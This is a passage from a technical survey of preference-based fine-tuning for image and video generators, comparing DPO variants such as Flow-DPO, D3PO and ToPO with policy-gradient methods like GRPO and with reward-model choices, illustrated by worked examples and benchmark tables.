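Since xₜ = (1−t)·x₀ + t·x₁ and v = x₁ − x₀, the noise can be written as x₁ = xₜ + (1−t)·v. A predicted velocity v̂ therefore implies a noise estimate of xₜ + (1−t)·v̂. Subtracting the estimate from the true noise leaves (1−t)·(v − v̂), and squaring gives

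‖noise error‖² = (1−t)² · ‖velocity error‖²

The pixel from the introduction to flow models provides a check. At t = 0.25, its mixture was 0.5, its true noise −0.4, its true velocity −1.2 and its predicted velocity −1.0. The implied noise estimate is 0.5 + 0.75 × (−1.0) = −0.25, which is off by 0.15. The squared noise error is therefore 0.0225, which equals 0.75² times the squared velocity error of 0.04.

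Substituting this into the diffusion loss turns beta into a schedule, βₜ = β·(1−t)². The table shows its size for β = 500, and what happens to the logit of 0.75 if the velocity errors in the worked step stay the same:

| t | (1−t)² | βₜ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 405 | 0.608 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 125 | 0.188 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.0075 |

Liu and colleagues tried this schedule, then replaced it with a constant beta in the version they call Flow-DPO. The factor in the schedule appears only because the diffusion loss weights noise errors equally at all noise levels, which is already a simplification, whereas a constant beta weights velocity errors equally. Neither choice follows from the KL-constrained objective, so researchers have to choose between them by experiment. Liu and colleagues point to a precedent in ordinary diffusion training, where dropping the theoretical weights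 improved the samples.

### The Flow-DPO experiment

The generator was an internal research model at Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video generator. It was a text-to-video transformer with one billion parameters, trained as a flow model. Liu and colleagues labeled the pairs with the plain average of VideoReward's three scores. They trained for one pass through the data with a batch size of 64, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Training all the weights could degrade the model or make it collapse.

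"Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback" compares Flow-DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the winners and with reward-weighted regression. Reward-weighted regression is ordinary flow training in which each clip's velocity error is multiplied by exp(reward), so a clip with a reward of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as a clip with a reward of 0. Both methods move the model toward good clips but not away from bad ones.

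The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which VideoReward scored the fine-tuned model's clip above the original model's. A rate of 50% means no change. VideoGen-Eval is a third-party set of prompts, and Liu and colleagues assembled TA-Hard to test prompts with complex content.

| Method | VBench total | Visual quality, VideoGen-Eval (%) | Motion quality, VideoGen-Eval (%) | Text alignment, VideoGen-Eval (%) | Text alignment, TA-Hard (%) |
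|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.19 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 82.31 | 61.27 | 76.13 | 46.35 | 57.75 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 82.27 | 59.05 | 69.70 | 48.35 | 55.71 |
| DPO with βₜ = β(1−t)² | 80.90 | 88.44 | 91.23 | 28.14 | 38.03 |
| DPO with constant β | 83.41 | 90.95 | 81.01 | 68.26 | 73.24 |

With the time-dependent factor, the model's clips matched their prompts less well than the original model's, and its VBench total was the lowest of all. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the visual and motion scores rose so much while prompt matching fell. With a constant beta, all three win rates were well above 50%. The time-dependent factor still gave the higher motion win rate on every set of prompts, and on TA-Hard it also gave the higher visual win rate, 84.29% against 77.46%.

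Because VideoReward also supplied the training labels, the high win rates partly reflect the generator learning what VideoReward scores highly. VBench, an independent check, gives much less favorable results. The constant-beta model improved from 78.46 to 80.26 on VBench's measures of text alignment but fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19, on its measures of visual quality. VideoReward rated the same model higher on visual quality in 93% of comparisons on the VBench prompts. Both evaluations therefore support a gain in text alignment, but only VideoReward supports a gain in visual quality.

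Human annotators also compared the constant-beta model with the original on VideoGen-Eval prompts. Two people reviewed each sample, and a third settled disagreements. Liu and colleagues report that these judgments confirmed the automatic results. The human study covered only those two models, so the ranking of Flow-DPO above the other training methods is based on automatic scores. All of the results come from one private generator.

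### Why the factor hurts

Liu and colleagues explain the failure by interpreting beta as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At t = 0.9 the penalty is only a hundredth of its full strength, so the model can drift almost freely at high noise. They argue that the model then prioritizes alignment at those noise levels, overfits there and becomes prone to reward hacking.

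This describes where training would end up if it ran long enough. To reach any given margin, the velocity errors at t = 0.9 have to change 81 times as much as at t = 0.1, since βₜ is 405 at one level and 5 at the other. But beta is also the scale inside the sigmoid and, as in the original loss, it multiplies the gradient:

∇L = (βₜ/2) · σ(−m) · ∇(d_w − d_l)

At the start of training, every margin is 0, so σ(−m) is 0.5 at all noise levels. If the velocity errors respond about equally to the weights, the gradient at t = 0.9 is 81 times smaller than at t = 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on low noise at first, which is the opposite of the explanation. The two gradients become equal only once σ(−m) at t = 0.1 has shrunk by a factor of 81, which requires a margin of about 5.1, or an error difference eight times as large as in the worked step. The optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradient of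 each weight, but this does little to restore the balance because the same weights are used at all noise levels.

The results fit this second explanation better. Layout and pose form at high noise and fine detail at low noise, so a model that mostly learns at low noise should produce sharper clips without matching the prompt any better. When sharpness and text alignment compete in one averaged score, text alignment may even get worse. Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment with labels for text alignment alone, which removed this competition. The text-alignment win rate on VideoGen-Eval was then 55.95% with the factor and 65.49% without it, so the factor weakened learning but did not harm text alignment.

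The constant version had better text alignment at every value of beta that Liu and colleagues tested. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the factor (1−t)², which averages one third over uniformly drawn noise levels, just makes beta too small overall. They suggest that uneven weights across noise levels lead to uneven training, which agrees with the gradient calculation but is hard to reconcile with their claim about priority at high noise. Recording the margin separately for each noise level during training would settle the question.

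Since beta plays both roles, the effect of changing it is hard to predict. Xu and colleagues tried values from 500 to 4,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the average score from PickScore, a reward model for images, stayed between 21.40 and 21.54 with no consistent trend.

### One label for every step and region

Whether or not beta is constant, the loss applies the preference label for the finished output at each sampled noise level and to every part of the picture. Xu and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may be preferred only because its number is legible, although the two images also differ by chance in pose, background and lighting. At high noise the digits are invisible, so an update there can only push the model toward the preferred image's pose and background.

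*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) defines the value of a noisy image as the average final reward that the pretrained model would reach from it, and the advantage of a step as the resulting change in value. The final reward equals the starting value plus the sum of the advantages. Suppose a winner's path starts at a value of 1.0 and moves to 1.3, then 0.9, then a final reward of 1.4. The advantages are +0.3, −0.4 and +0.5. The middle step was a mistake that the last step repaired, but labeling the finished image as the winner marks all three steps as good.

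#### D3PO

D3PO, from Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, works on the individual steps but keeps the single label. It treats denoising as a series of decisions, in which the current noisy image is the state and the next, cleaner image is the action. The loss compares the winner's action with the loser's at each step:

L = −log σ(β · log[π_θ(aʷ|sʷ) / π_ref(aʷ|sʷ)] − β · log[π_θ(aˡ|sˡ) / π_ref(aˡ|sˡ)])

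D3PO splits the path into steps because training on a whole path at once would take too much memory. A path has 20 to 50 noisy images, and Yang and colleagues estimate that each needs about 6 GB even with LoRA, for a total of more than 100 GB. D3PO also trains on the paths the model took, so it doesn't need to substitute paths from the noising process. But it has to save every intermediate image, and it can't use pairs from an existing collection of finished images.

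Yang and colleagues assume that if the final image is better, every step on its path was better too. They compare this to reinforcement learning for games, where every move in a won game may receive a reward of 1. The occasional bad move in a won game averages out over many matches. The same can happen here with enough pairs, though the updates are noisier.

D3PO's derivation also has a gap. In ordinary DPO, the normalizer Z cancels because both outputs share a prompt. In D3PO, the two paths share their starting noise, so Z cancels at the first step, but after that the winner and loser are in different states with different normalizers. The paper's formula for the optimal policy omits Z.

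D3PO still worked. With labels from an automatic aesthetic score or from file size, it improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 nearly as much as methods that used the scores themselves. In a second experiment, people compared how well images matched the prompt. On 300 test prompts, raters favored D3PO's images 55.7% of the time, against 18.7% for a reward-weighted method, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for fine-tuning on the preferred images. Neither experiment compared D3PO with Diffusion-DPO, so they do not show that using recorded steps is better than using noised images.

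#### SPO and reward models for noisy images

Step-aware Preference Optimization (SPO), from 2024, labels each denoising step separately instead of applying the finished image's label to every step. A reward model that can score noisy images does so at each step, and SPO builds preference pairs from those images. Jiang and colleagues class SPO as a hybrid because it trains the reward model while DPO is running.

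Training such a reward model requires preferences between noisy images, which people cannot easily provide. According to Liu and colleagues, SPO assumes that if image A is preferred to image B, it remains preferred after both receive the same noise. This is reasonable at low noise. At t = 0.9, however, the image has a weight of only 0.1 in a flow model's mixture of image and noise, and a difference such as a legible number has practically vanished. The reward model then has to predict the preference from whatever is still visible, usually the rough layout.

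Liu and colleagues made the same assumption when they trained a reward model on noisy video, building it from the early layers of a video generator. They used it to guide generation directly, not to build preference pairs. On motion quality, guidance from this model beat the unguided generator in 74.6% of comparisons. Guidance from a reward model trained only on clean video won 38.6%, so it was worse than no guidance. A developer who has a good reward model for finished outputs therefore cannot simply apply it halfway through denoising.

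#### ToPO

Token-Oriented Preference Optimization (ToPO) keeps one label per pair but weights its effect differently across image positions and noise levels. The weights come from the frozen reference model that DPO already uses, so ToPO needs no second reward model. Xu and colleagues add the same noise to the winner and the loser at four levels, run the reference model on both, and compare its errors at each position. If the errors at one position are 0.1 and 0.4, that position gets a contrast of 0.3, regardless of which image won. Averaging the contrast over noise levels gives a weight for each position, and averaging it over positions gives a weight for each noise level.

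Two images generated from the same prompt differ almost everywhere, so contrast alone would also emphasize irrelevant background. ToPO therefore uses the reference model's cross-attention, which links each word in the prompt to regions of the image. It gives high scores to words whose regions have high contrast, then projects the scores back onto the image. In the robot example, this should raise the weight of the chest area if the number differs between the two images. The position weights then multiply the squared errors in the Diffusion-DPO loss, and the noise-level weight multiplies the logit, but the label still decides the direction of the update. ToPO also adds a small loss based on the average of the two images, which encourages the model's predictions for that average to be closer to those for the winner than to those for the loser.

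Xu and colleagues used ToPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL for 500 updates on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human comparisons. In a blind study with 16 participants and 300 prompts, the SDXL version won 63.3% of comparisons against Diffusion-DPO on overall preference and 65.3% on agreement with the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO scored 0.812 on ImageReward, an image reward model, and Diffusion-DPO scored 0.250. Most of that gap came from ToPO's starting model, which was already fine-tuned on winners and scored 0.642, so ToPO itself added 0.17. In a fairer comparison, with the same starting point and schedule for both methods and three random seeds, ToPO still did better on all five automatic measures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on three of the five for SDXL.

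It is less clear that the weights help because of where they are placed. Replacing them with uniform weights lowered PickScore from 21.54 to 21.24. Shuffling them into random positions gave 21.38, about halfway between the two, even though shuffled weights carry no information about the image. On ImageReward, shuffled weights scored 0.741, below the 0.769 for uniform weights. Each figure comes from a single run, and removing only the noise-level weights lowered PickScore as much as making all the weights uniform, so run-to-run variation may explain part of the pattern.

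All of these tests used human labels and image diffusion models. ToPO has a further weakness when the labels come from a reward model, because its weights depend on where the reference denoiser's errors differ, and those areas may not be the parts of the picture that determined the label.

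## Choosing between DPO and policy gradients

DPO trains on stored preference pairs, while policy-gradient methods generate and score new outputs throughout training. The two approaches differ in how much compute they need and how stable training is. In most published tests on image generators, they also reach different levels of reward.

### What each method computes

A DPO update takes four forward passes per pair, two through the trained generator and two through the reference, and backpropagates only through the first two. The reward model takes up no memory during training because it has already scored the samples. With LoRA, the reference doesn't need its own copy of the weights, because switching off the added matrices turns the trained generator back into the reference.

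Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples outputs from the generator and scores them. Each output's advantage is its score minus the reward predicted by a value network, which is trained alongside the generator. PPO raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It limits each update by tracking the ratio between an output's current probability and its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction, the output stops contributing to the gradient.

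Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the limit on the ratio but drops the value network. It generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four clips of the walking dog, with their invented scores, have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.745:

| Clip | Score | GRPO advantage | Role in DPO |
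|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.21 | Winner |
| B | 0.9 | 0.54 | Unused |
| C | 0.3 | −0.27 | Unused |
| D | −0.6 | −1.48 | Loser |

GRPO trains on all four clips, and how much each one affects the update depends on its score. But dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences. Scores of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would give advantages from 1.34 to −1.34, so a group of clips with nearly equal scores affects the model about as much as a group with clear differences. If all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. *OP-GRPO* (2026) lists such degenerate rewards among the main obstacles to efficient training.

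GRPO also applies one advantage to every denoising step of an output, so it has the same credit-assignment problem as DPO with labels on finished images.

| Method | New outputs during training | Held in memory besides the generator |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | None | Reference |
| PPO | Every round | Reference, reward model, value network |
| GRPO | A group per prompt, every round | Reference, reward model |
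| Backpropagation through the reward | Every update | Reward model and decoder, with the intermediate results needed for the gradient |

PPO and GRPO need the reference only if they use a KL penalty, and the reward model can run on separate machines.

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that, on an H200 GPU, one forward pass for a 512 × 512 image took 13.2 milliseconds and backpropagation to the LoRA weights took 17.9. At those speeds, a DPO update on one pair takes 4 × 13.2 + 2 × 17.9, or about 89 milliseconds. Generating four candidates with 40 steps each adds a one-time 2.1 seconds. A GRPO update with 24 images and 10 steps takes about 13.8 seconds per prompt: 3.2 for sampling, 7.5 for the trained model's forward and backward passes, and 3.2 for the reference model. Roughly 156 DPO updates would take the same time. These estimates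 leave out scoring and decoding, and they don't measure how much the model learns from each update.

### Adding randomness to a flow sampler

A policy gradient needs to know how probable each denoising step was. A flow model's usual sampler has no useful answer, because once the starting noise is fixed, every step has exactly one result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding fresh noise at each step and adjusting the rest of the step so that the images at each noise level keep the same distribution. Their update is

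next x = xₜ + [v + (σ²/2t) · (xₜ + (1−t)·v)] · Δt + σ · √|Δt| · ε

where v is the predicted velocity, ε is the fresh noise, and Δt is negative because generation runs from t = 1 to t = 0. The expression xₜ + (1−t)·v is the model's estimate of the noise already in the image, so the correction removes a little of the old noise to make room for the new. The amount of fresh noise is σ = a·√(t/(1−t)), with a = 0.7 in most of their experiments.

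The pixel from the earlier examples had a value of 0.5 at t = 0.25, a velocity of −1.2 and a noise estimate of −0.4. An ordinary step of 0.1 would take it to 0.62. With a = 0.7, σ is 0.404, the correction moves the center to 0.633, and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.128. The next value now follows a Gaussian distribution, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. Suppose the sampler draws 0.70. Training then moves the predicted center toward 0.70 if the finished image scores above its group's average, and away from 0.70 if it scores below.

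Liu and colleagues found that a noise level of a = 0.1 left too little variety to learn from, while too much noise ruined the images, so that every reward was zero and training failed. They also cut the sampling steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster with the same final reward. The 10-step images had visible defects, but GRPO only has to rank them against each other.

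*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of noisy sampler for both diffusion and flow models. It starts all outputs in a group from the same noise, because separate starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training on video. It trains on a random 60% of the denoising steps and omits the KL penalty by default, since Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it.

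DPO needs no noisy sampler, since it takes finished images and adds noise to them itself. Some newer methods also avoid the noisy sampler. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that GRPO succeeds because it compares outputs within a group, and that the policy gradient is unnecessary. Its method, DGPO, generates groups with the ordinary sampler and splits each group into above-average and below-average outputs. It then applies a DPO-style loss to the two sets, weighting each output by the size of its advantage. In the dog example, the weights in each set add up to 1.75, so the normalizer Z cancels as it does for a pair. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) also removes the noisy sampler, after reinterpreting GRPO as a form of contrastive learning.

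### Backpropagating through the reward model

A reward model is a neural network, so it can supply gradients as well as a score. If the generator's output feeds directly into it, backpropagation computes how each pixel should change to raise the score and how the generator's weights should change to produce those pixels. ReFL does this for images, and VADER, from *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024), does it for video. Diffusion-DRF (2026) also does this, using a frozen vision-language model as the reward.

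A gradient carries far more information than a single number, so learning is fast. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports visible changes in the images of FLUX, a flow model, within 30 training steps, while GRPO needs more than 100.

Backpropagation needs extra memory to keep intermediate results from the denoising steps it trains, the decoder and the reward model. Xue and colleagues describe this as a particular problem for video. The reward must also be differentiable, which rules out a program that counts objects or compares the letters in an image with the prompt. Direct access to the gradient also makes it easier to find small changes that raise the score without improving the picture.

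### The argument that DPO is more stable

Rafailov and colleagues trace part of PPO's instability to its baseline. The ideal baseline is β · log Z, which was 1.03 in the three-output example. Subtracting it from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, but without it, the policy gradient can become very noisy. Adding 100 to the rewards of A, B and C, for example, doesn't change their ranking, but a policy gradient with no baseline would then push up the probability of every sampled output with a strength of about 100. The important differences of 1 or 2 would show up only after averaging over many samples. A value network can estimate the baseline, but it has to learn at the same time as the generator and can be hard to train. DPO doesn't need this estimate because the baseline term cancels.

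This argument applies only partly to GRPO, which has no value network and takes its baseline from the group. That baseline seems to help a good deal. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) added per-prompt groups to DDPO, a 2023 policy-gradient method for diffusion models, and training became much more stable.

DPO's data and labels stay fixed, which is another advantage over both methods. If a bad update damages the generator, the next batch of DPO pairs is unaffected, whereas in GRPO the generator has to learn from its own damaged outputs. Storing old samples doesn't easily solve this. *OP-GRPO* found that naive reuse also causes instability, because the samples stop matching what the generator now produces.

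Policy gradients have been unreliable for training image and video generators. Xue and colleagues report that DDPO always diverged when they applied it to flow models, and that earlier policy-gradient methods became unstable with more than about 100 prompts. *V-GRPO* (2026) shows sudden loss spikes while training FLUX.1-dev. Limiting the probability ratio helped training withstand these spikes, but a KL penalty did not. On the video model Wan2.2, *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Flow-GRPO's reward collapsed and then recovered within the first 50 steps, while DanceGRPO made no gain.

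None of this guarantees that DPO gives better results. In the Wan2.2 experiment, Flow-GRPO overtook the paper's steadier method given a larger budget. DPO can also collapse, for instance when beta is too small.

The reward can also rise steadily while image quality falls. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detection to check the number, color and position of objects. Accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without a KL penalty, but DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. DPO has a similar problem, since its loss can fall steadily on pairs whose labels favor the wrong qualities.

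### The evidence from language models

The first experiments favored DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews with positive sentiment, using a classifier as the true reward. They measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps across 22 training runs with different methods and penalty settings. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against a version of PPO with access to the true reward. Since DPO and PPO share an objective, the result suggests that PPO did not optimize it well.

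In GPT-4's evaluations, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO's, with each method at its best sampling temperature. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which were not in either model's preference training data, with a win rate of 36% to PPO's 26%.

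These experiments used models of at most six billion parameters and 2023 implementations of PPO, and later work reversed the ranking. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks, but that better preference data mattered more than the choice of method. In 2025, Xue and colleagues described DPO for language models as using less compute than policy gradients but performing consistently worse.

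### A comparison on an autoregressive image generator

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token. Both methods can therefore calculate exact probabilities, without the approximations that DPO needs for diffusion models or the noisy sampler that GRPO needs for flow models.

DPO and GRPO were both trained on 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark whose prompts describe several objects in detail. Each method got four images per prompt, and DPO used the best and the worst as its preference pair. The compute was nearly equal. With the reward model HPS, DPO took 2.99 hours on eight A100 GPUs and GRPO took 2.92. Training took 0.67 hours of DPO's time, and generating and scoring images took the rest.

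They tested the models on T2I-CompBench and then on GenEval, whose short prompts ("a photo of...") look quite different from the training prompts:

| Reward | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| ImageReward | 49.76 | 55.67 | 79.26 | 77.67 |
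| UnifiedReward | 48.01 | 53.91 | 80.99 | 80.03 |
| Fine-tuned outcome reward model | 53.11 | 55.10 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own metrics | 50.01 | 57.81 | 79.44 | 78.86 |

DPO scored higher than GRPO on prompts like those used in training with all five rewards, by an average of 5.0 points. On GenEval, GRPO scored higher with all four rewards tested, by an average of 1.25 points. DPO training with either HPS or ImageReward slightly lowered the model's GenEval score.

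DPO's five-point lead over GRPO is large enough to take seriously, at least with four images per prompt, but it shrank with more images. At 16 images, with HPS as the reward, DPO scored 52.85 and GRPO 51.99. GRPO uses every extra image, whereas DPO still picks two, which become more extreme as the group grows.

The GenEval result is less robust. When Tong and colleagues tripled the number of training prompts, DPO overtook GRPO, with DPO's score rising to 79.25 and GRPO's falling to 78.21. GRPO may generalize better from a small set of prompts, but differences of a point or two between what appear to be single runs are weak support for a general rule. The evidence is similarly weak for their finding that DPO is more sensitive to the choice of reward model, since its GenEval scores varied by 2.72 points across the four rewards and GRPO's varied by 1.81.

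### Comparisons on diffusion and flow models

Published comparisons on diffusion and flow models mostly favor GRPO, at least on the reward used in training. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with Flow-DPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, once with GenEval as the reward and once with PickScore. Every method used groups of the same size, and Flow-DPO trained on the best and worst image of each group. Flow-GRPO won clearly on both tasks. A version of Flow-DPO that generated its pairs from a recent copy of the model every 40 steps came second, ahead of Flow-DPO with pairs from the original model. Several of the same researchers had developed Flow-DPO, so they presumably knew how to tune it.

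Xue and colleagues ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training each method separately on HPS and on CLIP score, a measure of how well an image matches its text:

| Method | HPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO with freshly generated pairs | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL (reward backpropagation) | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

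DPO barely changed the model in this test, but it has produced clear gains elsewhere, so the settings of this run may explain the result. ReFL and DanceGRPO nearly tied, which is more informative because it suggests that a policy gradient can do almost as well without using the reward model's gradient.

Both tests measure success by the reward itself, which favors whichever method pursues it hardest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, looked at what happens to the rest of the image. Their method, GDRO, is a relative of DPO that trains on stored groups of 16 images, and it reduces to DPO when a group has two images and the label is hard. They trained FLUX.1-dev to render text, with a text-recognition program as the reward, and had people compare the results. The percentages show how often people chose each model's image as the best:

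| Model | Score from the text reader | Best prompt alignment (%) | Best image quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | – | 26.67 | 33.10 |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.10 | 33.81 |
| Flow-GRPO, stopped early | 0.87 | 16.90 | 17.86 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained further | 0.95 | 9.52 | 8.09 |

At the same reward, people chose GDRO's images for quality almost twice as often as Flow-GRPO's. Further training raised Flow-GRPO's reward to 0.95, partly by making the text very large and the scene unnatural. People saw little benefit, and in 83% of comparisons they found no difference in text accuracy. The study covers one task, and the researchers were testing their own method, but comparing quality at equal reward is fairer than comparing rewards alone.

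A third possibility is that the choice of loss matters less than training on groups of freshly generated images. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* reports that DGPO, which uses a DPO-style loss, raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 97% and trained nearly 30 times faster than Flow-GRPO. If that holds up, Flow-DPO performed worse than Flow-GRPO mainly because it discarded 22 of every 24 images.

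Reported speedups over Flow-GRPO may partly reflect its implementation. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* measured overheads of more than 75% in Flow-GRPO's official code, which a better implementation could avoid. GRPO is also getting faster. On FLUX.1-dev, the method in *V-GRPO* converged twice as fast as MixGRPO, an earlier variant.

Of these head-to-head tests of DPO and GRPO, only the one by Tong and colleagues matched total compute, and it used an autoregressive model. None of the tests used a video generator, where sampling takes the most compute.

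### What developers use

In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that production models relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because older policy-gradient methods had been unstable at scale. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO appeared the same month, and developers adopted GRPO quickly.

The technical report on Alibaba's Qwen-Image, from August 2025, describes using DPO for most of the preference training, because offline training scales well, and then GRPO for a smaller round of fine adjustments. This order is practical because DPO can correct common faults with little compute, so the fresh samples GRPO needs, which take more compute, go to faults that the improved model still has. The report isn't proof that the combination beats either method alone, since developers' reports seldom include that experiment.

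Many video systems have a language model rewrite the user's short prompt into a detailed description, and this model can be trained instead of the generator. VPO (2025) trains it with DPO, using preferences between rewritten prompts that are based partly on the resulting videos. A language model's probabilities can be computed exactly, and it takes much less compute to train than a video generator, but a better prompt can't fix a fault that the generator shows with every prompt.

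### Conditions that favor each method

DPO has the advantage when sampling takes a lot of compute. *VideoDPO* used 40,000 clips in total. Xue and colleagues' default GRPO settings are 32 prompts per iteration and 12 outputs per prompt, so 300 iterations would take 115,200 outputs. If each clip takes one GPU-minute to generate, that is 667 GPU-hours for DPO and 1,920 for GRPO. Repeated runs widen the gap, since trying five values of beta with DPO needs no new clips, while five GRPO runs would take 9,600 GPU-hours of sampling. Xue and colleagues used 64 H800 GPUs for text-to-video training.

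A weak reward model is another reason to prefer DPO on stored pairs. With stored pairs, the reward model scores only outputs from the original generator, which are probably similar to its training data. GRPO keeps using the reward model to score outputs from a generator trained to raise those scores, so the reward model's errors have more chances to accumulate. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS alone, the HPS score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but the images looked oily and GenEval accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP score as a second reward raised GenEval accuracy to 0.687, but HPS rose only to 0.343. A developer who can't find a second reward to cover the first one's weaknesses has less reason to use GRPO.

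GRPO is most attractive when a program can check the output, for example by counting objects or checking the spelling of a sign. The score stays meaningful however much the generator changes, and fresh samples show which errors remain. Flow-GRPO's largest gains were on such tasks, with GenEval accuracy rising from 63% to 95% and text accuracy from 59% to 92%. But a spelling check doesn't penalize other flaws in the picture, which is why FLUX began to produce oversized lettering. These runs still need a KL penalty and a separate measure of image quality, and it may be best to stop before the reward reaches its maximum.

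## Choosing and testing the reward model

Any program that can rank two outputs for the same prompt can label pairs for DPO, but different kinds of programs make different mistakes.

### The kinds of scorer

Image preference models are the oldest kind. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-following, describes several. PickScore is CLIP, a network that matches images with text, fine-tuned on about 500,000 comparisons from users of a public website. ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 expert annotations that also covered agreement with the prompt, so its score gives more weight to that agreement. The first two versions of HPS (Human Preference Score) also used CLIP. HPSv3 instead uses a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), trained on about a million comparisons.

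Giving the reward model more data still helps, but each additional vote helps less. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. They trained FLUX.2 by reinforcement learning with reward models built from different amounts of this data, and a language model judged the results against the original FLUX.2. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them.

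Some image scorers ignore the prompt. The aesthetic predictor in *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on a family of generators, rates only the image, so it would score a beautiful cat above a plain dog even when the prompt asks for a dog.

Developers can apply an image reward model to video by averaging its scores for individual frames. This can catch errors such as an animal with a fifth leg, but the average stays the same if the frames change order, so it contains almost no information about motion. *Thinking with Frames* (2026) presents a frame-based model for spotting structural distortions. The model predicts overall preferences slightly less well than video-based models.

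Video reward models take several frames together, in order. VideoScore predicts the ratings people gave to single clips. VisionReward answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a clip and takes a weighted average of the answers. LiFT writes out its reasons and then gives a score from 1 to 3. Such a coarse scale is a problem for DPO because a pair with equal scores has no winner. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran LiFT on 8,000 pairs of clips, and 61% of the pairs tied.

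General vision-language models can also act as judges without training on preferences, but they tend to give everything a similar score. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate clips from 1 to 5. The average was 4.75, and only 58 of 240 pairs got two different scores. A more useful score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "5", the score is 4.4. This method separated 239 of the 240 pairs, and the ranking matched people's in 79.5% of them. Adding a written rubric nearly doubled the spread of the scores, but accuracy was lower, at 75.4%, so a wider spread does not mean better rankings.

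The last option is to add up separate scores for qualities such as sharpness, smoothness and agreement with the text, as *VideoDPO* does with OmniScore. Each score is easy to inspect, but the total leaves out any quality that isn't scored.

### What the scorers miss

The IsoVRBench tests are a good way to compare these kinds of scorer, because each pair differs in a known way. Li and colleagues took a generated clip and made a worse version of it, for example by cutting it into six segments and shuffling them. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the original, with 50% as chance:

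| Scorer | Segments shuffled (%) | Frames held so that motion stutters (%) | One detail of the prompt changed (%) | Smaller generator, same prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 45.0 | 54.2 | 78.0 | 89.6 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 | 71.7 | 86.7 |
| VideoReward | 60.8 | 71.6 | 74.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 58.9 | 64.7 | 71.4 | 85.5 |
| People | 100 | 93 | 98 | 98 |

Of these models, PickScore is the best at telling a strong generator from a weak one, but it is no better than chance at telling whether a clip runs in the right order. The video models are not much better at judging order. With more frames, VideoReward improved to 66.1% on shuffled clips, but GPT-4.1 got worse.

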